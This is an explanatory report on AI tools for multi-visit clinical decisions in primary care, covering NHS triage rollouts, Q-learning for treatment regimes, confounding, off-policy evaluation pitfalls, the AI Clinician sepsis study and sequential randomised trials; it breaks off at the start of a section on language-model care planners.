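# AI Systems for Sequences of Clinical Decisions in Primary Care: How They Work and How They Are Kept Safe

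## Decisions over time in primary care and the tools that support them

Primary care is the part of a health system that people contact first and return to over many years. In the UK it centres on general practice, where general practitioners (GPs) work with nurses, pharmacists and receptionists, keep the patient's record and decide who needs a hospital specialist. Family physicians, general internists and nurse practitioners do much the same work in the US. Practices in England held 388 million appointments in the year to early 2026, according to *Record GP access figures* (2026), a release from NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) there.

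A GP tests, treats, waits, reviews and adjusts, so most primary care appointments build on earlier ones. A sequence of decisions is a series of linked choices about one patient over time, in which each choice changes what the clinician knows or can do at the next. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now recommend several steps of a sequence, and a few carry out some of the steps themselves.

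### Why one decision leads to the next

Patients often see a GP before their illness is recognisable. Two weeks of tiredness may come from a virus, poor sleep, depression, anaemia, an underactive thyroid or, rarely, cancer, and at the first visit the patient may look much the same in each case. Testing everyone for everything would not solve this, because serious disease is uncommon among people who see a GP with an ordinary symptom. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 of these patients have a given disease, and a test detects 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. For every 1,000 patients tested, it would flag about 104, of whom only four or five would have the disease.

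GPs often use time as a test. A virus usually clears within a fortnight but an underactive thyroid does not, so a second visit can settle a diagnosis that was unclear at the first. Waiting can harm the patient if the disease turns out to be serious. Clinicians limit that risk by safety-netting, which means telling the patient what to watch for, when to return and how follow-up will happen if the first assessment is wrong.

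Long-term conditions also tie decisions together. A patient with diabetes, high blood pressure and arthritis may take drugs for all three, and some arthritis painkillers raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, so a clinician who changes one treatment has to check the others. A routine blood test takes a day or two to come back and a specialist's opinion takes weeks or months, and the clinician has to choose what to do in the meantime. Only one in five doctors thought that coordination between primary care and hospitals was effective, according to *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors.

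Different clinicians often make successive decisions about the same patient. A patient may see a GP in March, a nurse in April and a pharmacist in May, each relying on the previous clinician's notes. A doctor who remembers that this patient never complains will take a complaint more seriously than a stranger would, but the record rarely includes this knowledge. Clinicians also have little time to acquire it. LBC's *Labour's NHS plans 'set to fail' without funding hike for GPs* reports that 36% of the members who answered a recent Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) survey felt they had time to build relationships with patients during appointments.

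### One patient, four contacts

Ruth, an invented patient, is 62 and has high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, a condition in which blood sugar runs too high. She takes ramipril for her blood pressure and metformin for her diabetes. Patients on either drug need regular blood tests of kidney function, because metformin can build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly and ramipril can reduce kidney function. Ruth should have the test every year, but her last one was 16 months ago. Her blood pressure is still above target, so a GP adds amlodipine, which relaxes the walls of the arteries. Swollen ankles are a common side effect of amlodipine, but they can also be a sign of heart failure, kidney disease or vein problems.

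| Contact | What is new | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0: visit to a GP | Home blood pressure readings above target; kidney test four months overdue | Treat now or take more readings? Which drug and dose? Take blood today or leave Ruth to book the test? When to check the effect? |
| Week 6: online request | Ankles swollen by the evening; still no kidney test | How urgent is it? Ask about breathlessness, or about swelling in one leg only? Which clinician should see her, and how soon? Get the blood test done first? |
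| Week 7: visit to a different GP | Examination of legs, heart and lungs; new blood pressure reading | Is amlodipine the likely cause? Continue it, lower the dose, switch or add a drug? Which tests? What should Ruth watch for at home? |
| Week 9: call from the practice pharmacist | Kidney result; a fortnight of home readings | Does the result change the explanation? Adjust any of the three drugs? Who reviews her next, and when? |

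The GP in week 7 could stop the amlodipine and raise the ramipril instead, but would first want a recent kidney result. Whether one exists depends on choices other people made in weeks 0 and 6. The GP could also prescribe a water tablet for the swelling, but this may start a prescribing cascade, where one drug treats the side effect of another. Doing nothing for two weeks is also an option at every contact, and may be a good one if Ruth knows when to come back sooner.

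### From a risk score to a policy

Software has long helped GPs with single predictions. QRISK3, a calculator widely used in UK practices, estimates a patient's probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from age, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and other factors. If Ruth's figure were 20%, her GP would have a good reason to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. But the figure would be almost useless in week 7, because her GP could not use it to tell a side effect from heart failure, decide when to do the blood test, or compare stopping amlodipine with continuing it.

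In a system that recommends a sequence of decisions, the *patient state* is the information the system has about the patient when it makes a recommendation: history, results, current drugs and earlier assessments. An *action* is anything the clinician or the system can do next, including waiting. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each patient state. *Feedback* is new information after an action, such as a blood pressure reading, a side effect or a missed appointment, and it changes the patient state for the next decision.

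If *s* is the patient's state, a risk score estimates P(*Y* | *s*), the probability of some event *Y* given that state. A policy π selects an action, *a* = π(*s*). The patient then moves to a new state *s′*, which depends on both *s* and *a*, and the policy applies again. Valuing an action therefore requires assumptions about later actions. Starting amlodipine with a blood test and a review four weeks later is a different plan from starting it with neither, even though the prescription is the same. Statisticians call the formal version of such a plan a dynamic treatment regime, which has one decision rule for each stage of care.

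The patient state can also be an outdated or incomplete description of the patient. Ruth's record in week 6 contains a normal kidney result that is more than 17 months old, and a program that reads "kidney function: normal" without the date will treat it as current. The record also does not show whether she takes the tablets every day.

Many of the newer tools use a *language model*, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is a familiar example. A language-model system is software built on such a model, often with a stored patient state and access to guidelines or other tools. Its policy is harder to inspect than a written protocol because the model generates each recommendation afresh from the text it receives, rather than following a table that pairs states with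 actions. A different wording of the same facts can lead to a different recommendation.

### Four kinds of tool

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis et al., 2026) distinguishes three types of system. Symptom checkers advise patients directly, often with no clinician involved. Clinical decision support gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or guideline advice within their normal work. AI triage collects the patient's own account and recommends how urgently the patient should be seen or where they should go. These types cover entry into care and single visits. Care over several contacts requires two more, and it helps to sort all five by who acts on the output as well as by what they do.

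| Kind of tool | Output | Who acts on it | Where Ruth might meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | An urgency level or a destination, such as a pharmacy or a GP | The patient, or the staff member who sorts requests | Week 6, when she reports her ankles |
| Advice during a visit | Possible causes, a drug warning, an answer from a guideline | The clinician in the room | Week 7, when the GP looks for a cause |
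| Planning across visits | A management plan: tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up | The clinician who approves the plan, then the colleagues who carry it out | From week 0 onwards |
| Delegated action | A finished step, such as a renewed prescription or a new dose | The software, within limits set beforehand | Between contacts |

The third column matters for safety at least as much as the second. A symptom checker and a practice's triage software might ask Ruth the same questions and reach the same answer. If that answer is "see a pharmacist this week" and it is wrong, a nurse who reads the triage software's output first has a chance to notice, whereas nobody has that chance if Ruth follows the symptom checker's advice directly. In delegated action, the software acts without a clinician's approval, so the limits on the software have to guard against the errors that a clinician's approval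 guards against elsewhere.

Deciding which steps to delegate takes judgement. In *Ten top tips on GP-AI (a pro-human provocation)*, Rughani (2026), a retired GP, would hand over tasks that rules can guide, such as coding, referral letters and managing long-term disease by protocol. He puts problems that depend on the relationship with the patient in a separate group. Titrating Ruth's blood pressure tablets, which means changing the dose in steps according to measured response, falls in the first group. Her swollen ankles are harder to classify, because a protocol for side effects applies only after somebody has decided that the swelling is a side effect.

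### The online request as a first step

In England, many sequences of decisions now begin with an online form. Since 1 October 2025, every practice has had to keep its online consultation system open throughout working hours for non-urgent requests, according to NHS England's *Millions more online consultation submissions by patients to practices in September*. Alamoudi and colleagues report that practices received about 2.7 million submissions in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) records 9.5 million submissions for that month, of which 6.1 million were clinical.

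Some of that growth comes from more complete counting. The total for February 2026 was 85% higher than a year earlier, but the rate per 1,000 patients, which NHS England used to allow for wider coverage, rose by 53.4%. The July total is too low because three suppliers sent incomplete data. Practices still received more phone calls than online submissions in February 2026 (29.2 million against 8.6 million), although one patient may call several times about one problem.

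Staff or software must rank these forms, and the ranking matters because the GP contract that began in April 2026 requires same-day appointments for urgent needs, according to the UK government's *Better access to GPs with same-day appointments for urgent care*. The online route is for non-urgent problems, but Pulse, a magazine for GPs, has reported patients using the forms for chest pain and rectal bleeding. Many practices sort the forms without AI. At Brondesbury Medical Centre in London, an experienced GP reviews each one, and most patients have a booking link or a clear plan within an hour, a doctor there says in NHS England's *GPs managed record number of online requests in October*.

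AI triage takes over part of that sorting. A new tool in the NHS App asks about symptoms, adapts its questions to the replies, and then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The plan is to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all App users by April 2028. The rollout will start in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). Clinicians will review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it, as UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports. Reviewing all the advice nationally would use much of the staff time that the tool is expected to save.

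The case for the rollout relies on one practice in Sussex, where NHS England reported a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone. Two complainants challenged this figure with the Office for Statistics Regulation. *The 29% AI miracle statistic*, their account in Trust the Evidence, reports that the regulator has asked NHS England to clarify which intervention the figure measures, because AI call management was apparently already running in the baseline period. The data NHS England released in September count calls rather than people and show a fall of about 27.5% after adjustment for working days. Even an undisputed fall in queues would be weak evidence that patients reached the right service.

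Research on accuracy does not fill the gap. Alamoudi and colleagues cite controlled evaluations in which the area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. At 0.9, a model would rank a random urgent patient above a random non-urgent one nine times in ten. But of the 22 triage studies in a review they discuss, 19 took place in emergency departments or hospitals, and the three from primary care used written cases or interviews. None tested AI triage on real patients in routine general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues mention a few early deployments elsewhere, including a model for respiratory symptoms in Icelandic clinics.

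The design of the online consultation form may also affect whom the patient sees next. *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* (Ge and Clarke, 2024) analysed 287,194 responses to a 2022 patient survey. One system had longer forms, and practices fitted it into their work in different ways. Patients' odds of seeing their preferred GP were 18.9% lower at practices that used this system heavily than at those that used it little. Another system had a short free-text form and a single workflow, and heavier use of it tended to go with higher odds. The data came from a single point in time, so the practices with heavy use may already have differed from the others. Only 170 practices had the short form, compared with 2,423 that had the longer ones.

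A sequence can also fail before anyone makes a clinical decision. When the supplier Silicon Practice collapsed in October 2026, several practices warned that forms sent shortly before the outage might never have reached clinical staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Hundreds of NHS GP Websites Go Offline*. If Ruth's form were lost this way, the practice would not know about her ankles, and she would be waiting at home for a reply.

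### What is in use in late 2026

UK GPs use AI mainly for paperwork. The RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that 28% of GPs use AI tools at work, based on a survey that the college analysed with the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity. In the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, 57% of the 597 respondents who named their tasks used the tools for notes and documentation, and 28% used them to support clinical decisions. If those respondents are typical of all users, roughly 8% of GPs were using AI to support clinical decisions in 2025. The focus groups suggested that more were trying it out.

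A separate survey, reported in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025), covered only generative AI, which produces text or images, and found that 95% of GPs had received no formal training. The RCGP's list of guidance, with entries as late as October 2026, still includes no national guidance specific to general practice.

Note-taking tools affect later recommendations, even though they make none themselves, because today's note becomes part of the patient state at the next contact. Liliana Laranjo, who led the international review behind the University of Sydney's *AI in primary care* (2025), warned that these tools can miss important personal details. Her review drew on evidence from the US and the UK and found that AI note-taking, chatbots and patient apps are increasingly used, mostly without thorough evaluation. Most of the studies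 it covered relied on simulations.

In both countries, drug alerts and risk scores are routine, AI note-taking is spreading fast, and some clinicians consult chatbots during or after a visit. Online requests are routine in England, while AI triage is moving from pilots to wider use. Planning across visits and delegated action are still largely experimental. Delegated action is being piloted in the US, including in Utah, where software renews prescriptions.

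American investors expect much more. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in November that Oura, which makes smart rings, plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. Pifer Parduhn also reported that some experts expect AI to let doctors manage more patients or to replace doctors altogether. The planned purchase is good evidence of what Oura thinks patients will accept, but it doesn't yet show how such a service would handle a patient like Ruth over nine weeks.

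## Learning treatment rules from patient records

Patient records hold millions of treatment decisions and much of what happened afterwards. Researchers can use them to estimate which choices led to the best results, and derive a treatment policy from those estimates instead of writing one by hand. Statisticians look for the optimal dynamic treatment regime. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines this as the regime that would give the best average outcome if everyone in the population followed it.

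Computer scientists approach the same task through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. Letting a program experiment freely on patients would be unsafe. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) explains that most of the medical work is therefore offline, meaning that the program learns from a fixed set of records of what clinicians chose.

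### Working backwards from the outcome

Learning adds one element to the patient state *s*, the action *a* and the policy π. A *reward*, *r*, is a number that scores what happened after an action. A patient with *T* visits supplies a chain *s*₁, *a*₁, *r*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, *r*₂ and so on, and the value of a policy is the average total reward of patients who receive the actions it gives:

*V*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ᴛ], with *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ) at every visit.

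The program looks for the policy with the highest value. In many studies the only reward comes at the end, for example if the patient survives 90 days.

Q-learning, a common way to find such a policy, estimates a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) describes it as the "quality" of giving a treatment now and following the best regime afterward. The best action in a state has the highest *Q*. Since *Q* at the first visit depends on the results of later decisions, the calculation starts at the last visit and works backward, a procedure called backward induction.

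To illustrate the steps, suppose 2,000 people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started either drug A or drug B, and their GPs reviewed them at three months. Patients whose blood pressure was at target stayed on the same treatment. For the others, the GP either raised the dose or added drug C. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the patient is at target after a year and 0 otherwise.

| First drug | At three months | Next step | Patients | At target after a year |
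|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At target | Carry on | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| A | Above target | Raise dose | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| A | Above target | Add C | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| B | At target | Carry on | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| B | Above target | Raise dose | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| B | Above target | Add C | 100 | 70 (70%) |

Drug A looks better at the first review, with 60% of patients at target compared with 50% for B. It still looks slightly better after a year, when 620 of the 1,000 patients who started A are at target, compared with 610 of those who started B.

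Q-learning begins with the second decision. The patient's history at that point, *h*₂, consists of the first drug and the three-month result. The program estimates *Q*₂(*h*₂, *a*₂) = E[*Y* | *h*₂, *a*₂] for each option. In this example, the estimates are the percentages in the last column. Adding C is the better choice for patients above target on either drug.

The program then replaces each patient's actual outcome with the outcome expected if the second decision had been the best one. *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates* (2024) calls this a pseudo-outcome and writes it as the maximum of *Q*₂ over the available second treatments. The pseudo-outcome is 0.80 for anyone at target at three months, 0.40 for those above target on A, and 0.70 for those above target on B.

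Averaging the pseudo-outcomes gives the value of each first drug:

*Q*₁(A) = 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.64

*Q*₁(B) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.75

The learned policy is to start with B and add C if the blood pressure is still too high. A did better in the raw records because when B failed, GPs usually raised its dose, which seldom worked.

Real patient histories include age, kidney function, other drugs and much else, so hardly any two are the same. Analysts therefore fit a statistical model for each *Q* instead of reading percentages from a table. If the model for the last stage has the wrong form, its errors enter the pseudo-outcomes and distort the model for the stage before. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) warns that such errors accumulate back to the first decision.

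### Reasons that never reach the record

The case for starting with B rests on the 100 patients who had C added to it, and the table does not show why their GPs chose C. Suppose the GPs raised the dose of B when they suspected that a patient was missing tablets, added C when they trusted the patient to take everything, and did not record these judgments. Suppose also that C is no better than a higher dose of B, and that 70% of reliable tablet-takers and 20% of other patients reach the target with either option. If all 100 patients on C were reliable, 70 would reach the target. If 120 of the 400 patients on a higher dose were reliable, 84 of them and 56 of the other 280 would reach it, for a total of 140. Both results match the table.

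On this account, adding C for everyone who fails on B would bring 42% of them to target instead of 70%. Starting with B would then be worth 0.61. If the figures for A are sound, starting with A is worth 0.64, so the program would recommend the wrong first drug. Two million records with the same proportions would lead to the same recommendation, with much narrower margins of error.

Confounding occurs when something missing from the analysis influences both the treatment and the outcome. Q-learning works only if there is none. *Q-learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Misclassified Binary Outcome* (2024) gives the formal condition that, once the recorded history is known, the choice of treatment at each stage has no further connection with the patient's future outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of hospital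 tools, describes this assumption as "rarely true" and gives the clinician's overall impression of the patient as an example of what records omit. The problem may well be worse in general practice, where a GP's impression can rest on 15 years of consultations.

Analysts can sometimes make up for the missing reasons by using differences between doctors. *Evaluating the Strength of Instrumental Variables* applies this idea to 2,561 patients at 139 London practices who needed a second diabetes drug after metformin. UK guidelines leave that choice to the clinician, and some GPs prefer DPP-4 inhibitors to the older sulphonylureas, for example because they expect fewer episodes of low blood sugar. Patients of these GPs are more likely to receive a DPP-4 inhibitor for reasons unrelated to their own health, so the GP's preference acts somewhat like random assignment. For the method to work, the preference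 must strongly influence prescribing in each period of treatment and must not affect patients in any other way. The second condition may fail if GPs who favour newer drugs also follow patients up more closely. The London analysis compares only two drugs, a much smaller task than finding a policy for every patient state.

### Irregular visits, convenient rewards and rare choices

The timing of visits can also mislead a program. People who feel well skip reviews, so the records contain more readings from people who feel ill and get appointments and tests. Blood pressure also varies from day to day, so a patient who comes in after an unusually high reading at home will often have a lower one next time, whatever the GP prescribes. The program can wrongly attribute that drop to a new tablet. Filling the gaps in the records with estimated values doesn't necessarily help. As Zhao points out, a missing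 result may reflect how closely clinicians were watching the patient, and an estimated value can erase that information.

Many programs also need decisions at regular intervals, but the timing is irregular for both outpatients and hospital patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a diabetes simulator to test the effect of forcing irregular events into fixed windows. An insulin change could land in the same window as the low or high blood sugar that had prompted it, which reversed cause and effect. Averaging within windows also hid some dangerous readings. In a separate test on a simple grid game, all three learning methods performed worse on the regularised data. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) has since released more than 375,000 insulin decisions from intensive care with their original irregular timing.

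Rules for dividing care into stages can also exclude the patients who matter most. *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens* used records from 55,246 patients with type 2 diabetes in an Ohio hospital system. It merged prescriptions less than 90 days apart into one treatment stage and kept only patients whose first two stages each lasted more than 180 days. A patient who stopped her first treatment after four months because it made her ill would be excluded.

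The reward is usually a measurement that stands in for health. For diabetes it is often HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and for hypertension it is blood pressure. Both respond within months, whereas strokes and kidney failure take years to develop. But a policy that drives HbA1c as low as possible can cause dangerous episodes of low blood sugar, and one that does the same with blood pressure can cause falls. Designers can subtract points for such harms, but enough benefits can still outweigh them. If a visit at target earns 1 point and a hip fracture loses 10, a policy that leads to one more fracture and 11 more visits at target gets a higher score. Zhao would keep absolute clinical exclusions out of the reward for this reason, and would treat a policy that changes greatly with small changes in the points as evidence that the study's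 goals are not settled.

A reward can also introduce confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a preprint from the company JLK, used hospital records of 44,894 people with stroke in South Korea. The program chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins. The main reward was based on disability after three months and ranged from 0.1 for no symptoms to −1.3 for death. On this scale, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101, and the statistical evidence looked strong (p = 0.0002).

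Disability at three months depends heavily on the severity of the stroke, which also influences treatment. Rhee therefore used each patient's condition on admission to predict their outcome, then subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. The gain fell to 0.0033, and to 0.0025 after a similar correction to the penalty. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the whole fall.

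The same data show that a program may have few records of unusual treatment choices to learn from. Nearly 59% of the stroke patients left hospital on two antiplatelet drugs, and 1.7%, or about 760 people, on one antiplatelet drug alone. When a program picks the option with the highest estimate, it tends to favour options that looked good by luck in a few patients. If only ten patients had had C added to B, and seven had reached the target, the table above would still have shown 70%. Some newer methods, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the estimates for actions with little data. This makes the policy more cautious, but it doesn't correct for confounding.

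### Judging a new policy by old decisions

Researchers normally have to assess a learned policy before anyone uses it, and they have only records of care under other policies. Off-policy evaluation estimates how the new policy would have performed. The most direct method gives each past patient an importance weight. If μ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that past doctors chose action *a* in state *s*, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability under the new policy, a patient's weight is the product over all visits:

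*w* = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / μ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of *w* × *R* over all patients, where *R* is each patient's total reward. A fixed policy always gives the same action in the same state, so π is 1 where the doctor followed it and 0 where they did something else. A single disagreement makes a patient's whole weight zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) likens the method to picking out the past patients whose care happened to match the policy.

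Few patients receive care that matches a new policy over many visits. Suppose the policy covers ten visits, and past doctors had a one in two chance of choosing its action at each. The chance that a patient's care matches the policy at all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the records of 10,000 patients contain about ten matches. Each of those ten patients has a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If the reward is 1 for avoiding a stroke, each matching patient without a stroke adds about 0.10 to the estimate. With eight such patients, the policy appears to keep 82% of people free of stroke. With 12, the figure is 123%, which is impossible.

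Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate is always between 0 and 100 percent. In this example, it averages the results of the ten matching patients, and one more stroke among them would still move the estimate by ten percentage points. If the doctors had agreed with the policy nine times in ten, about 3,490 patients would have matched. Policies are therefore easiest to evaluate from records when they would change care the least.

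With real data the weights vary, and researchers report an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that this size can be far below the number of records. In Rhee's stroke study, the effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 people, even though each patient had only two decision points.

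Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards like Q-learning but uses the new policy's action at each stage instead of the best one. It uses all the records, but depends on the model being right where data are thin. Taking a policy's value directly from the *Q* estimates that produced it gave figures 5 to 131 times larger. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights. Unrecorded reasons for treatment decisions are a problem for all of these methods, so agreement among them is less reassuring than it looks.

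### The AI Clinician, a hospital precedent

The best-known learned treatment policy comes from intensive care. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that used reinforcement learning to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs, and doctors disagree about how much of each treatment to give. The program learned from 17,083 admissions at one US teaching hospital. It summarised 48 measurements every four hours and chose among 25 combinations of doses, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death.

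The researchers built 500 versions of the AI policy, chose one by weighted importance sampling, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians, and less fluid on average than they gave.

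Both kinds of evidence have the weaknesses described above. The data covered up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 decisions, and fluid doses were close to the recommendation only about 36% of the time, so few patients can have been treated according to the policy throughout. Patients who received the recommended doses may also have been easier to treat. If standard doses failed in the sickest patients and doctors then departed from them, mortality would rise as doses moved further from the recommendation, even if the recommendation had no merit. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the program had used some laboratory results before doctors could have seen them, and called for prospective trials.

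A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tested four forms of importance sampling on sepsis records and found all of them unreliable for that problem. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* later explained how a plainly bad policy could score well. One example is a policy of never treating anyone. Doctors nearly always treat critically ill patients, so the records of those who died rarely match this policy and their weights fall towards zero. The remaining patients were mostly well enough to go without treatment, and they survived. The policy therefore gets a high score, although it would kill many people.

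Jeter (2019) challenged the paper in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and complained that such work had faced little oversight, partly because of its complexity. The developers gave further details of their methods in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Rhee adds that the original paper did not report a check by fitted Q-evaluation.

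The developers later tested the software in hospitals. According to Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, they first showed off-duty intensive care doctors its recommendations for recent UK patients. The next study was to run the software in real time in four intensive care units. Imperial College London's protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes an observational study of whether the software is robust and reliable. A good result would make a trial safer to run, but this observational design cannot show that the recommendations save lives.

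### Learned policies for outpatients

The largest recent outpatient study concerns drugs that lower cholesterol and other blood fats. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* (2025) presents Duramax, a system that learned from millions of prescribing decisions and is designed to prevent heart attacks and strokes over many years. Its reward is closer to what patients care about than a blood test alone would be. In a separate group of patients with more than 29.7 million total months of treatment, Duramax had an estimated policy value of 93, compared with 68 for clinicians. Cardiovascular risk was 6% lower where clinicians' decisions agreed with its recommendations.

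The gap between 93 and 68 is in units of the study's own reward, so it does not mean that patients would do a third better. The 6% difference is easier to interpret, but it is small enough that confounding alone could explain it. Patients who attend every review and take every tablet give their clinicians more chances to adjust treatment, and they tend to have fewer heart attacks anyway. Duramax still has the strongest retrospective evidence among these outpatient policies, because of the size of its separate validation group and the choice of outcome.

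Other studies cover the mix of conditions that Ruth has. *Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) modelled blood sugar, blood pressure and cardiovascular risk together in 16,665 patients of outpatient clinics in New York. *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* used a Singapore registry with 189,520 patients and 6.4 million outpatient visits, or about 34 visits per patient over six years, and set aside a fifth of the data for evaluation. If each visit involved a choice between two options and past doctors agreed with a new policy half the time, about one patient in 17 billion would have received the treatment the policy recommends at every visit.

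Researchers often compare patients whose care matched the model's recommendations with patients whose care did not. *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning* looked at complications and blood pressure in patients whose treatment followed the recommendations of its model, which decides whether a patient should take one, two or three blood pressure drugs. Doctors often add a third drug because two have failed, so the number of drugs is also a sign of how hard the disease is to treat. Without a very full record, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the third drug from the reason for prescribing it.

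*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy*, a review, describes a neural network that learned from 16,917 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure to predict which drug combination would work best after a year. Its performance was modest, though better than physicians' practice in the same data. Nobody had validated it elsewhere, and most of the patients were white. The model makes only one treatment choice and has no rule for what to do if that choice fails. *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* produces a treatment plan over time. It allows only monotone plans, in which treatment never becomes weaker as the patient's condition worsens, so that a clinician can follow the logic.

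*Markov Decision Process–Based Personalized Follow-Up Planning for Type 2 Diabetes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to everyday primary care. The team used records of 41,398 patients from ten community health sites to plan when each patient should next have contact with the service and in what form. GPs make this decision at nearly every appointment, but drug studies tend to ignore it. The team tested its risk-prediction models on outside data, but a follow-up plan based on an accurate risk model can still be poor. The benefits and costs of the plans are projections over 12 months.

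None of these outpatient studies tested its policy prospectively, by giving the recommendations to clinicians and following new patients' outcomes. Zhao describes the whole field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Two trials come close to such a test. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof-of-concept trial of a system that sets insulin doses. A randomised trial in US community health centres, listed by Syfrah, uses reinforcement learning to tailor text messages that encourage people with type 2 diabetes to take their tablets. It can show whether the messages work, but the program does not choose which drugs the patients take.

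### Randomising every decision

A trial can remove the influence of doctors' hidden reasons by assigning treatments at random. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, assigns patients to a first treatment at random and later, depending on how they respond, assigns them at random again. In the blood pressure example, half the patients would start A and half B, and those above target at three months would have an equal chance of a higher dose or of drug C. A GP's suspicion about missed tablets could no longer influence who gets C, and patients who take their tablets reliably and those who don't would be spread across both options in similar proportions. The trial would therefore test whether the 70% in the last row of the table is accurate.

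Such trials also solve one difficulty of importance weighting, because the researchers set the probabilities themselves. A patient who responded to B had a one in two chance of following the rule "start B, add C if needed", and a patient who did not respond had a one in four chance. The weights are therefore 2 and 4, and nobody has to estimate them from past behaviour.

*Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* calls these trials (SMARTs) the gold standard for studying treatment regimes and gives an example from cancer pain. Patients first received either five sessions of training in coping skills or one. The researchers counted a 30% fall in pain as a response, then randomised everyone again between two options, which depended on the patient's first treatment and whether they had responded to it.

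The main drawback of these trials is the number of patients they need. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* covers 80 of them, and the completed ones had a median of 360 participants. If the blood pressure trial had 360 people, 180 would start B and about 90 of those would still be above target at three months, leaving 45 for the higher dose and 45 for drug C. With groups of that size, the trial could detect a difference as large as 35% against 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a more realistic difference, such as 35% against 45%, it would need about 370 patients in each group, or roughly 3,000 at the start. The largest trial in the review had 2,876 participants.

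A SMART looks less expensive when the alternative is a series of separate trials. *Simulating A/B testing versus SMART designs for LLM-driven patient engagement* compared the two approaches for messages that invite people to preventive care. In one scenario with 1,000 participants, a SMART cost $17.90 for each additional patient who responded, compared with $128.10 for three separate tests of the same total size. These figures come from a simulation, and messages are much cheaper to vary than drugs, which need monitoring and follow-up visits.

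These trials are also short. Median follow-up in the 80 trials was 12 months, which is long enough to measure blood pressure or HbA1c but usually too short to count strokes, so most trials of this kind in primary care would still have to use an indirect measure of health. More than nine in ten had only two rounds of randomisation. A policy for ten visits with two options at each has 1,024 possible paths, and no trial could enrol enough patients to test them all. A SMART can compare a few simple rules, such as what to add when the first drug fails. The best-performing rule would then need a further trial against ordinary care, in which GPs are free to ignore it.

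## Language-model systems that plan care across visits

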